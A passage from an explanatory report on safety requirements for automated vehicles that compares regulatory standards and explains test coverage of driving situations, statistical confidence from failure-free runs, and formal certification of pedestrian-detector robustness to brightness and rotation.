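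| Rule | Core requirement | Closest position | Who sets the numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMVSS 127 | No contact in set scenarios | Task success | The regulator, except for the number of runs |
| UN rules of 2026 | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Human performance | Mostly the manufacturer, in a safety case that others assess |
| ISO 21448 | No unreasonable risk from the system's limitations | Task success | The manufacturer |
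| ISO/PAS 8800 | Model requirements derived from vehicle safety | Task success | The manufacturer |
| Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, and as much resilience as possible | Reduce every loss | The provider |

Under the last four, an approver still has to ask the developer for all three parts of an acceptance threshold: the range, the performance and the confidence.

### Which combinations the tests covered

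Even a very large number of test runs without a failure can leave out the condition that matters. Situation coverage is the share of situations on a defined list that testers have tried at least once. If the list divides light levels into tenfold bands, FMVSS 127 requires tests in the lowest band (0.2 lux or less) and the highest (2,000 lux or more) but none in the four between, so it covers two of the six. If the list also distinguishes clear air, rain and fog, there are 18 combinations, and the standard still covers two.

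The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose that a tester wants five light levels, five kinds of clothing, four speeds, four kinds of weather and three walking directions:

5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 1,200 situations

Testing each of 1,200 situations once gives 100 percent coverage, but one success leaves a failure rate of up to 95 percent plausible in that situation. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent would take 299 runs without a failure in each situation, or about 359,000 runs in total.

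A tester can use fewer runs by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. In this example, 25 well-chosen runs include every kind of clothing at every light level, every light level in every kind of weather, and so on. They would expose a car that always fails with reflective clothing at 20 lux. They could miss a car that fails under those conditions only if it is also raining, and they would probably miss one that fails under them only a tenth of the time.

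To find weaknesses, a tester should spread the runs across conditions, including rare ones. But to estimate how often the car will fail in use, she should sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur on the road, or correct for the difference afterwards. If a dangerous combination of conditions is much more common on real roads than in the test, 299 evenly spread runs without a failure don't show that the failure rate on those roads is below 1 percent.

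The list itself may be incomplete. The NIST study of stop signs simulated all 972 combinations on its first list, but the simulator left out motion blur. ADAC notes that neither the law nor the approved assessment protocols require tests with reflective clothing. If a list omits clothing, a car can reach full coverage without being tested on a road worker in reflective clothing. Testers should therefore add situations as crashes and near misses reveal them, and coverage should fall when they do.

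### What a mathematical proof can add

Tests at 10 and 20 lux don't show how a network performs at 15. For a particular image, formal certification can prove that the network's answer stays the same at every value in a range.

A simple case is a detector that adds up pixel values, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. Suppose that the total for one image is 2.0 and the weights add up to −8. Brightening every pixel by b changes the total to

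2.0 − 8b

For any b from −0.2 to 0.2, the total stays between 0.4 and 3.6, so the detector reports the pedestrian at every brightness in the range. Checking the two ends is enough to prove this.

In a real network, the score can dip between the ends of the range. A certification program therefore calculates the lowest and highest values each artificial neuron could take over the whole range and carries these limits through to the output. If the lowest possible output is above zero, the answer can't change.

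The limits can be too cautious. Suppose two neurons both have the value b, where b runs from 0 to 1, and the output is the first minus the second plus 0.5. The true output is always 0.5, but a program that treats the neurons separately must allow for one being 0 while the other is 1, so it calculates a range from −0.5 to 1.5 and the proof fails. If it divides the range of b into quarters and checks each one, the neurons can differ by at most 0.25, so the calculated output stays between 0.25 and 0.75 and the proof succeeds. Finer slices give tighter limits but take more computing. With 100 slices each for brightness, rotation and size, there are a million cases for every image.

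Rotation is harder to certify than brightness because it moves the image content across the pixel grid. Each new pixel is a mixture of several old ones, and the mixture changes with the angle in a complicated way. A certification program can calculate limits for each pixel over a small range of angles and then proceed as before. The resulting proof covers rotations of the picture, as if someone had tilted the camera. It doesn't cover changes of viewpoint, such as walking round a pedestrian, because these reveal parts of her that the original picture doesn't contain.

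The same caution applies to lighting, because dusk brings shot noise, headlamp beams and reflections that adding a constant to every pixel does not reproduce. A robustness proof covers only the changes it specifies. It also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same under those changes, so a network that misses a pedestrian in the original image will also miss her at every brightness level the proof covers.

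Certification therefore still requires a sample of images. If a developer certifies a detector on images of 299 different pedestrians and proves it correct on every one, she can claim with 95 percent confidence that it could be proved correct for at least 99 percent of similar pedestrians, over the whole certified range of brightness. Passing all 299 images in an ordinary test at one brightness supports a claim of correct detection only at that brightness. The certified claim still covers only single images, so someone would have to show separately that the car stops.
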